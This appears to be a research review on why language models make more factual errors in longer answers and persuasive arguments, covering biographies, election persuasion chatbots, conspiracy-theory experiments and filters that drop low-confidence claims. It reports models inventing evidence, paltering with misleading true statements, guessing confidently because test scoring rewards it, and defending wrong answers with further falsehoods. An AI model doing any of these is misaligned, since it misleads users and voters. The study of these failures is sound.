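| First 100 words | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Next 100 words | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Next 300 words | 89.4% | 10.6% |

GPT-4o's error rate nearly doubles after the first hundred words and then stays almost the same. Its average accuracy keeps falling between 200 and 500 words mainly because the more accurate opening makes up a shrinking share of the text.

Results for normal biographies in the planted-error experiment support this. Accuracy fell from 97.1% in the first sentence to 92.0% in the second. The average for everything after the first sentence was 90.8%, only about a point lower than the second sentence alone. An opening sentence usually says who somebody is, what they do and when they were born, which are the facts a model is most likely to have learned well.

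GPT-4o therefore seems to have a few facts about each person that are nearly certain, and many more that are about 90% reliable. It runs out of the first kind almost immediately, but does not run out of the second within 500 words. When the researchers confined it to a single part of a person's life, it had fewer of the 90% reliable facts to use, and its error rate kept rising.

The arithmetic is only approximate. The averages combine famous people with obscure ones, so some biographies may get steadily worse while others hardly change. A 500-word biography is also a separate text rather than an extension of the 100-word one, and GPT-4o sometimes treats the same fact differently in the two. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it wrote that he was chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word biography, it dated his appointment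 to 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as wrong. They use this sentence to illustrate facts exhaustion, but GPT-4o had given a different date for the same appointment in the shorter biography.

The checker could also exaggerate the fall in accuracy. BAFE counts any fact it can't confirm as an error, and obscure facts are harder to confirm even when they are true. If longer texts contain more obscure facts, measured accuracy will drop even if the model isn't wrong more often. BAFE disagrees with human judges on about one fact in nine, while the differences in these experiments are only two to four points. A modest bias against obscure facts could therefore explain much of these differences, including the advantage of writing about two topics.

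Zhao and colleagues ran the length and topic experiments only on GPT-4o because they needed a model that reliably writes the requested number of words. They acknowledge that they couldn't observe facts exhaustion inside the model. They inferred it from GPT-4o's output and from the failure of the other two explanations, but there may be others. For instance, a model with more space might use more exact dates and figures, which are easier to get wrong than general statements even when the model has learned the subject equally well.

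### Asking for the same facts in a long answer

Whereas GPT-4o could choose which facts to put in its biographies, the models in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) had to answer set questions. The study covered 600 topics, half from heavily viewed Wikipedia pages and half from rarely viewed ones, with five factual questions on each. Sixteen small open models answered each question on its own, and then all five in a single longer answer. The combined request about the Punic Wars, for example, asked when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, who fought in them, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with.

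In the long answers, the models got 51.3% of the first questions right but 30.1% of the fifth, a drop of about 5 percentage points per question. Running out of reliable facts can't explain this drop in the usual way, because the models didn't choose what to write about and so couldn't use their best facts first.

However, the later questions may have been harder. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, which tend to begin with the most important facts. The scores also suggest that the first questions were easier. Most models got between 30% and 50% right when they answered questions one at a time, and it would be odd for them to do better on the first of five questions asked together unless first questions were easier than average. At least part of the 21-point fall therefore probably reflects the familiar pattern of well-known facts coming before obscure ones, though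 here the questions set that order rather than the models.

The scoring also differs from the persuasion research. A skipped question counted as a wrong answer here, but the persuasion experiments wouldn't have counted an omitted fact at all. Small models may well lose track of the fourth or fifth part of a request, which would lower their scores here without adding any false claims.

Even so, all but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than when they answered them together. In a long answer, they sometimes failed to give facts that they could give when asked directly, as GPT-4o may have done with the judge's appointment.

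Obaid ul Islam and colleagues looked for the cause inside four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They switched off each model's components one at a time to see which ones an answer depended on, then compared those components between short and long answers. The two answers shared 31.6% of the components that either one used when the model was right both times, and 27.2% when it was right only once. The difference is small but statistically significant. It suggests that a model may process the same question differently in a long answer, and can get a fact wrong there despite having learned it.

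Right and wrong answers also came in runs. The chance that the next answer was correct was 57% after four correct answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each success or error making another more likely. That seems to conflict with the finding that errors in GPT-4o's biographies hardly affect later facts.

But runs like these can appear even if no answer influences the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, with equal numbers of each kind of topic and each answer independent of the others. Four correct answers in a row almost always mean that the topic is popular, so the chance of a fifth is about 60%. Three wrong answers usually mean that it is obscure, so the chance that the next is correct is about 24%. The assumed rates are invented, but the resulting chances are very close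 to the observed figures. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each fact with the average for its own biography, which removes differences between well-known and little-known people.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Models learn some facts more reliably than others, and the more reliable ones usually come first, whether the model or the questioner decides the order. Small models also get some facts wrong in long answers that they get right in short ones, so they can make more errors without running out of reliable facts. Asking the five questions in random order could separate these two sources of error. If accuracy still fell from the first question to the fifth, question difficulty couldn't be the reason.

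### From biographies to political argument

Biographies are easy to check, but they are a less reliable guide to how much accuracy models lose in political arguments. GPT-4o's accuracy in biographies fell by 4 points between 100 and 500 words, while the information prompt lowered the accuracy of some models by 10 to 16 points. The biographies also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which lost relatively little accuracy under that prompt. None of the experiments on long answers described here used a model released in 2026, so they don't measure how much accuracy current models lose as they write more.

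In biographies, most of the fall in accuracy occurs as the model moves from very well-known facts to ordinary ones. The persuasion data leave out much of that range, because the information prompt called for unfamiliar facts and the claim counts excluded common knowledge. Most persuasion claims are therefore probably like those in the later parts of a biography, where GPT-4o's error rate barely changed. If so, the much larger falls in accuracy in the persuasion experiments need another explanation. An argument for a single policy may be more like the narrow topics, on which GPT-4o kept getting worse, or the prompt may have made the models choose less reliable facts from the start.

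In a conversation, the model also has less choice over which facts to use. It can choose freely in its opening message, much as GPT-4o did in the biographies. The listener may then ask what the policy would cost or whether it has worked elsewhere, and the model has to answer even if it hasn't learned those facts well. The results from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues may be more relevant to those replies, although their models were much smaller than the ones in the persuasion experiments.

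Mistakes may spread more easily in an argument than in a biography. The claims in an argument support one another, whereas a person's date of birth has little bearing on the films they made. If a chatbot wrongly states that free bus travel reduced traffic in some city, it may go on to say how large the reduction was and how much money it saved. The listener may also challenge the claim, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which models justified a wrong answer with further false statements. GPT-4o didn't have to defend the errors planted in its biographies, so their small effect there doesn't rule out a larger one in a debate.

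## Does the supply of true claims depend on the subject and the side argued?

If models make errors because they run out of true claims, they should run out sooner on some subjects than on others, and sooner on the side of an argument that the facts favor less. The evidence partly supports this for subjects that rarely appear in the text models learn from. Accuracy also differs between political sides, and between arguments for and against conspiracy theories, but those differences mostly don't fit the pattern a shortage would produce.

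A model could run short of true claims because few exist or because it has learned only a few of them. If only three towns have ever made buses free for under-25s, no chatbot can truthfully cite a fourth. But if a hundred towns have tried it and most of the results appear only in council minutes, a model may have learned about just five. A larger model, or one that searches the web, could find more examples in the second case but not in the first.

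A model with few true claims to draw on should start out accurate and then get worse quickly. If it makes many errors from its first few claims, it may know little about the whole subject, or it may be making things up. Average scores by subject or side can't be used to distinguish these cases.

### Well-known and little-known people

In 2023, Min and colleagues had language models write biographies and sorted the subjects by how often they appear in the text used to train models. ChatGPT's factual precision was 80% for the most frequently mentioned people and only 16% for the rarest. Every person had a Wikipedia page, so true facts about them were easy to find, but ChatGPT had learned too few of them. It still made about 35 claims per biography on average.

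PerplexityAI's factual precision also fell by half between the best-known and least-known people, even though it uses search. Some of that fall may come from the scoring. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's errors and found that about seven were claims that Wikipedia didn't directly contradict but that a reader would expect it to mention if they were true. Little-known people tend to have shorter Wikipedia pages, which leave out more true facts.

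Newer models are probably much more accurate on rare subjects. GPT-4o was 94.5% accurate in Zhao and colleagues' 100-word biographies of 183 people. At most about one in fifteen of those people could have had a score of 16%, even if GPT-4o made no errors about the others. The comparison with ChatGPT is rough because the two studies checked facts against different sources.

These results show that models are less accurate about people who rarely appear in their training data, but not that accuracy falls faster with length for those people, which is the more specific prediction of facts exhaustion. A model that has learned almost nothing about someone may be wrong from the second sentence onward.

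### Opposing candidates

Rarity can't explain differences between two sides that are both heavily covered. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and factual, to fit its arguments to the participant's views, and to focus on either policy or personality. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

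A Perplexity model with web access then scored the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Most were accurate, but in all three elections the chatbots were less accurate when they supported the right-leaning candidate. The Canadian and Polish figures below are for the standard prompt. The averages for the two North American elections are estimates from the published statistical models.

| Contest | Average accuracy score | Less accurate side | Gap between sides |
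|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | About 79 | Trump | 22.5 points |
| Polish presidential election | 79 | Nawrocki | 6.3 points |
| Canadian federal election | About 81 | Poilievre | About 2 points |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure | 90 (median) | Neither | 1 point, within chance |

These scores can't be compared directly with the percentages from Hackenburg and colleagues, which are shares of claims that passed a check. The scores also reflect flaws other than false statements. For instance, the checker gave one paragraph supporting Trump 90 out of 100 and noted that it was vague about his legal problems.

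A checker with a political bias could produce a gap like this. To test for such bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the US statements, with the checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. The group's average response leaned toward agreement for every verdict. In a separate test on 207 news articles, the checker's scores correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, compared with 0.62 among the fact-checkers. These results make it unlikely that bias accounts for a gap of 22.5 points. They are weaker evidence against bias as the cause of Canada's 2-point gap, especially since people who see a verdict before they judge it may be inclined to accept it.

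*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, suggests that the chatbots exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model learns both true and false claims from its training text. If that text contains more false claims supporting one candidate than another, the model will repeat more false claims for that candidate, however many true ones it has also learned.

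A smaller supply of true supporting claims would also produce a gap. Models have surely learned many facts about Trump, one of the most written-about people in the world, but fewer of those facts might support the case the chatbot had to make. The differences between countries fit either explanation, since both the training text and the facts vary by candidate.

The order of the messages is more informative. Lin and colleagues' statistical model implies that the pro-Trump chatbot's accuracy score rose from about 53 in its first message to 83 in its fourth, while the pro-Harris chatbot's rose from about 88 to 92, so the gap shrank from roughly 35 points to 9. If the pro-Trump chatbot had been running out of true claims, its accuracy should have fallen as the conversation went on, and the gap should have widened.

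Twelve other models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, also wrote opening replies to 400 of the participants. All 12 were less accurate when they argued for Trump, by an average of 49 points. So the largest differences appear before a model has had much chance to run out of facts.

These results don't fit the simple version of the hypothesis, in which accuracy declines as claims accumulate over a conversation. But a model could still run out of true claims within a single message. If the first message contained most of the claims, the model could have run short there and recovered when it turned to the participant's own points. Later messages may also have made fewer bold assertions.

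A shortage of true claims also makes it hard to explain another result from Canada, where some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to avoid facts and evidence. Its accuracy was about 2 points lower than under the standard prompt when it supported Mark Carney, and about 7 points lower when it supported Pierre Poilievre. If errors came from a shortage of true facts, a chatbot that used fewer facts should have made fewer errors. In Poland, the same instruction made almost no difference. Without evidence to cite, the Canadian chatbot may have made more sweeping statements, which the checker rated as less accurate.

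### Comparing many issues

A handful of contests can't establish how supply affects accuracy, because each differs from the others in many ways. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments covered 707 issues, but they published comparisons of accuracy between models, prompts and training methods, not between issues or sides. A much better test would use their data, which has about 660 claims per issue, to check whether the information prompt lowers accuracy more on issues with little published evidence.

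Researchers should measure the amount of evidence on each issue separately from the models' accuracy, for example by counting the relevant official statistics and studies. Otherwise, they might label an issue as short of facts simply because the models got it wrong. Comparing a model with and without web search on the same issues would then help show whether the limit was the available evidence or what the model had learned. Search should reduce errors where the evidence exists but the model hasn't learned it, and make less difference where there is little evidence to find.

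### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

The supply of true supporting claims should be smallest when the conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. After talking to a model that argued for or against the theory, they rated it again. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

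The first three studies used GPT-4o. The researchers removed its safeguards in the first study and used the standard version in the other two. In the first two studies, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they withdrew that permission and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The accuracy figures in the table are average scores out of 100 for claims that supported the model's assigned side.

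| Model and instruction | Accuracy arguing for | Accuracy arguing against | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent | 65.0 | 77.2 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | 67.5 | 87.0 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85.6 | 89.9 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

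In the second study, where standard GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, its claims scored 19.5 points lower when it argued for a conspiracy than when it argued against one. The third study suggests that most of this gap did not come from a shortage of true claims. When the model was told to be truthful, the gap shrank to 4.3 points, although it wrote about the same amount (roughly 1,250 words per conversation) and made almost as many relevant, checkable claims (an average of 12.0 per conversation across both sides, compared with 12.6 before). GPT-4o evidently had more true claims available in the second study than it used.

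The first study supports the same conclusion. Since nearly all the theories were false, there should have been plenty of true evidence against them. Yet 11.8% of the claims GPT-4o made against them without its safeguards were false, compared with 4.5% for the standard version. A model that is allowed to invent evidence may do so even when enough true evidence is available.

There are two reasons not to conclude that the supply was unlimited. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be truthful, it failed to argue for the conspiracy in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. The theories in these conversations may have had the least true support, and losing them would raise the average accuracy of the remaining arguments. The conversations also contained only about 12 relevant claims each,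 whereas the information prompt produced an average of 21.8 claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment. The counting rules differ, but a model that can find 12 true claims for a weak case may not be able to find 22.

The truthfulness instruction cut the persuasive effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by nearly two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6. In some conversations, the model argued against the theory or didn't take its assigned side, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, its arguments were about 64% as persuasive as before. By rough arithmetic, each of these changes accounts for about half of the total loss.

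The instruction barely affected arguments against conspiracies, but it seems to have weakened arguments for them much more. The models that were free to invent claims were about equally persuasive on both sides. David Rand, a co-author of the conspiracy experiments and of earlier persuasion studies, said of the earlier studies in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

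In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. When the models were told to argue for a conspiracy, the share of false claims was 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers assigned the models at random, so large differences in the theories discussed are unlikely to explain this. GPT-5.2 probably hadn't learned that many more supporting facts than the others, either. It mostly declined the task, arguing for the conspiracy in only 21.4% of conversations and against it in 62.5%. A model's response to an instruction to mislead can therefore affect its accuracy far more than the number of true claims available to it.

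### True claims that mislead

GPT-4o could find true claims in support of false theories because a claim can be true without giving much reason to believe the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot has to argue that governments secretly spray the public with chemicals from airliners. It can truthfully say that governments have run secret experiments on their own citizens, that aircraft have released substances to make it rain, and that airliners leave long white trails. A fact-checker would accept all three claims, but none shows that the trails contain anything harmful.

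Costello and colleagues use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. A model can palter by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or placing two facts side by side so that one seems to cause the other. Even the models that were free to make up claims paltered to some extent, since most of what GPT-4o presented in favor of conspiracies was accurate.

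In the quarter of conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, arguing for a conspiracy raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the 11.9-point average. With the truthfulness instruction, the increase in the most accurate quarter was only 5.1 points. The instruction may therefore have weakened the arguments in ways other than removing false claims, perhaps because the model added context or caveats. The comparison is imperfect, because the most accurate conversations in the second study may have been about theories with more true evidence behind them.

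The supply of true claims for a false conclusion is thus well above zero, because it includes every true fact that can be made to look relevant. This makes a shortage of good evidence harder to detect from claim accuracy. A model that runs out of good evidence may start making false claims, which lowers its accuracy. But it may instead use true claims that have little bearing on the conclusion, so its accuracy stays high while its argument gets worse.

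## Could a model stop when its reliable claims run out, and what would that cost?

A model could do this to some extent, because weak claims tend to change when it has to produce them again, and a filter could catch many of them that way. The filter might make a dense political argument less persuasive by two or three points on the 100-point scale. But little in a model's training or instructions leads it to stop, and someone who only wants to persuade has no reason to add a filter.

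### Why models keep going

One reason models don't stop is that the information prompt sets no stopping point. The persuasion reward model would also probably have ranked a reply low if it admitted that the evidence had run out.

There is also a more general reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident false statements to two stages of training. In the initial stage, a model learns patterns such as spelling well, but no pattern can tell it a stranger's birthday. They prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors, which gives roughly

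rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in telling valid statements from errors

The second rate comes from an imaginary test in which half the statements are valid, half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to classify each one. For arbitrary facts, the error rate of a model fresh from initial training should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A bus trial result mentioned in only one council report is a similar kind of fact. A model that has used up the widely reported results has mostly facts like this left.

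Later training could teach a model to leave such facts out. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers compare and choose models partly by these scores.

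OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that wrong answers lose points. To make an answer worthwhile only when the model is more than *t* confident, the penalty should be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, then

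expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Scoring by persuasion encourages guessing even more than these tests do, because a false claim may persuade the listener as much as a true one, whereas a wrong test answer earns nothing.

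The argument about tests is weaker for long answers. Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single questions, and they note that their framework would count a whole biography as an error if it contained one falsehood. A model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date, and factual precision doesn't penalize the omission. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also finds the case for guessing stronger in multiple-choice tests than in open answers. In long answers, the pressure to guess may come more from training on human preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and that reward models learn the same preference.

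A further objection is that Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess but don't show empirically how many come from each, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. Running out of reliable claims is a matter of missing knowledge, whereas the incentive to guess concerns why a model doesn't stop when it runs out.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about people, places and other subjects, gives a rough idea of how much the second cause can matter. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases. But Llama gave a false description in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. Two models with similar knowledge can therefore make very different numbers of errors. Models can also decline too often, as GPT-5-Mini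 and Claude Sonnet 4 did on about half the questions.

### Can a model tell which of its claims are weak?

The clearest recent numbers come from short questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, keeping the first answer if they did and abstaining if they didn't. The idea is that a model should give the same answer each time when it has learned a fact well, while a guess is likely to change.

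The article reports the share of right answers and a score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers. Subtracting the score from the share of right answers therefore gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Reduction in wrong answers | Reduction in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 68% | 14% |
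| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% | 8% |

In three of the four models, this check removed about two-thirds of the errors. It removed fewer from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined a third of the questions and so may have had fewer wild guesses left to remove. In every model, the check removed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so disagreement between answers helps identify the weak ones.

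However, a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong. A model that has learned a false claim from its training text can repeat it every time, so two matching answers don't prove that the claim is true. This is a particular problem in politics, where some false claims are very widely repeated.

The researchers also tested whether models could judge when to answer. They told each model that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so it should answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. Without the agreement check, all four models were overconfident. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, so they would have scored higher by never answering. All four were also overconfident at a threshold of 90%.

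Stating the penalty still helped. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score per question was 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

Checking claims in a long argument is harder. If a model gives two different dates for the same event, the disagreement is obvious. But if a bus trial appears in only one draft of an argument, the model may have chosen a different example in the other drafts, so a filter has to extract each claim and ask the model a separate question about it.

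When Tu and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT's biographies, the model rejected many true claims, so a filter based on its confidence would have removed them. The results from Obaid ul Islam and colleagues are more encouraging. Most of their small models were more accurate when they answered questions one at a time than when they answered them together in one long response, so asking again could correct some errors as well as detect them. Neither study covered political arguments, where a claim such as "the scheme was a success" is hard to turn into a question with one answer.

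### Dropping claims below a threshold

Even an imperfect confidence score can support a guarantee if someone first tests it on claims of known accuracy. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set out a way to do this. In outline, a developer who wants at least 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claims would take these steps:

1. Collect 99 answers like those the model will give in use, split them into claims, and have people check every claim.
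2. Give each claim a confidence score, for instance by asking the model about it ten times and counting how many replies match.
3. For each answer, find its highest-scoring false claim. That score is the cutoff for the answer, because dropping every claim at or below it leaves only true ones.
4. Sort the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and choose the 90th.
5. In each new answer, drop every claim that scores at or below the chosen cutoff.

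The guarantee comes from ranking the cutoffs. A new answer has its own unknown cutoff that would remove all its false claims. If the answer comes from the same mix as the 99 checked ones, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places when all the cutoffs are ranked from lowest to highest. The chosen cutoff is high enough in at least 90 of those places. With *n* checked answers and an acceptable failure rate of α, the developer chooses the cutoff in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

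The guarantee doesn't cover how much of the answer remains. Suppose the chatbot arguing for free bus travel makes 25 claims, ten of them false, and the model's ten replies about each claim match as follows.

| Matching replies out of ten | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 8 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 5 | 1 |
| 4–6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0–3 | 0 | 5 |

If the filter keeps claims with at least seven matching replies, 14 remain and 13 of them are true, an accuracy of 93%. Removing the last false claim requires raising the minimum to nine matches, which also removes five true claims and leaves eight. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off arises whenever true and false claims overlap in their scores.

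The more claims an argument contains, the harder this standard is to meet. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, five claims have a 90% chance of all being true, but 25 have only a 60% chance. For dense arguments, it may make more sense to limit the average share of false claims, say to 10%, and accept that many conversations will contain one or two false claims.

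The guarantee also holds only if the new answers resemble the checked ones. A cutoff chosen on sparse arguments might be too low for answers to the information prompt, which bring in less familiar facts. And because the guarantee is an average over all answers, a developer could meet the 90% target overall while doing much worse on issues with little published evidence.

### The cost in persuasion

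Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation, roughly 15.5 of them accurate (62%) and 9.5 inaccurate. If a perfect filter removed the inaccurate claims, the model would move opinion by about 2.9 points less, assuming the slope of 0.30 points per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this model moved opinion by 11.8 points on average across all prompts, so the loss would be about a quarter of its usual effect.

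The SimpleQA results give an idea of what a real, imperfect filter might do. The table applies each model's reductions in right and wrong answers to the same 25 claims.

| Filter | Claims left | Accuracy | Implied loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 62% | (baseline) |
| Perfect | 15.5 | 100% | 2.9 points |
| As effective as with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3 | 81% | 2.6 points |
| As effective as with Grok 4 | 14.4 | 79% | 3.2 points |
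| As effective as with Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.6 | 69% | 1.3 points |

A filter as good as GPT-5's would reduce persuasion nearly as much as a perfect one would, but leave about three false claims in each conversation. Grok 4's would reduce persuasion more than a perfect filter would, because it would also remove so many true claims.

These figures are only illustrations, because the 0.30 slope comes from comparing whole prompts, not from deleting single claims. The deleted claims might have been the most striking ones, or the listener might hardly have noticed them among 25. Removing a claim can also weaken others that depend on it.

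The 2026 experiments allow a second estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting the AI to human message lengths and speeds cut its claims from about 37 to 12 and its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, so losing 9.5 claims would reduce the effect by about 1.6 points. They also plotted persuasion against claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the number of claims counts equally. On that scale, going from 25 claims to 15.5 would reduce the effect by about 1.8 points. Both figures may be too high, because some of the 4.2 points could be due to the messages being shorter and slower.

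The same experiments suggest that removing false claims would make a model less persuasive. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only true claims persuaded people, the accurate count should have been the better predictor. But 13 groups is a small sample, and the two counts largely rise and fall together, so the difference may depend on a few groups with unusual accuracy.

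How much persuasiveness a model would lose by stopping also depends on why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities that they can't distinguish with their data. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a listener finds convincing, or listeners may take the sheer number as a sign that the case is strong. If the number itself impresses people, deleting a false claim reduces persuasion as much as deleting a true one. If people respond to the one argument that suits them, a filter could remove several weak claims about bus fares with little effect, as long as a good one remained.

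Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in their conspiracy experiment, although they instructed GPT-4o to be truthful instead of filtering its claims. The instruction barely weakened the model's arguments against conspiracy theories but reduced the effect of its arguments for them by nearly two-thirds. The number of claims hardly changed, so most of the reduction must have come from what the model said. Requiring accuracy may therefore make a model only slightly less persuasive when its position has good evidence behind it, but much less persuasive when it doesn't.

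Most of the loss would also be short-lived. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the extra claims fades at the same rate, an immediate loss of 2.9 points would shrink to about 0.4.

But even a small disadvantage gives a campaign a reason to leave the filter off, especially since listeners rarely notice the false claims. People in the 2026 experiments felt they learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on the audience than on whoever builds and deploys the model.

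### Keeping the number of claims up

A model might lose less by replacing weak claims instead of dropping them, for example by covering more sub-topics. A chatbot that has used its best facts about what free bus travel costs could move on to traffic, air quality and young people's access to jobs, where it still has reliable facts.

Splitting claims between two topics raised accuracy by two to three percentage points in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. This is the main evidence for the approach, but the experiment covered only biographies and didn't test persuasion. If the same gain applied to an argument with 25 claims, it would prevent fewer than one false claim per conversation. Spreading the claims over five or six sub-topics might help more, but a single policy has a limited number of relevant aspects, and the listener may keep asking about one of them.

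Covering more sub-topics could make an argument more persuasive by raising the chance that it includes the point that matters to the listener, or less persuasive by leaving each point with less support. A researcher could test this by having a model make 25 claims about one aspect of a policy in some conversations and five claims about each of five aspects in others, then measuring accuracy and opinion change.

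A model could also make its claims less exact. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful answer it is confident enough in, which might be the season of an event when it isn't sure of the date. The bus chatbot could likewise say that journeys rose after fares ended, without giving a percentage. This is still a checkable claim, so the count stays the same, but the model has fewer ways to get it wrong. The experiments on prompts and training don't show whether people find such claims as persuasive as exact figures.

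A model with web search could also look for a better fact when it runs out of its own. But Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because a model that finds nothing still scores better on most tests if it does.
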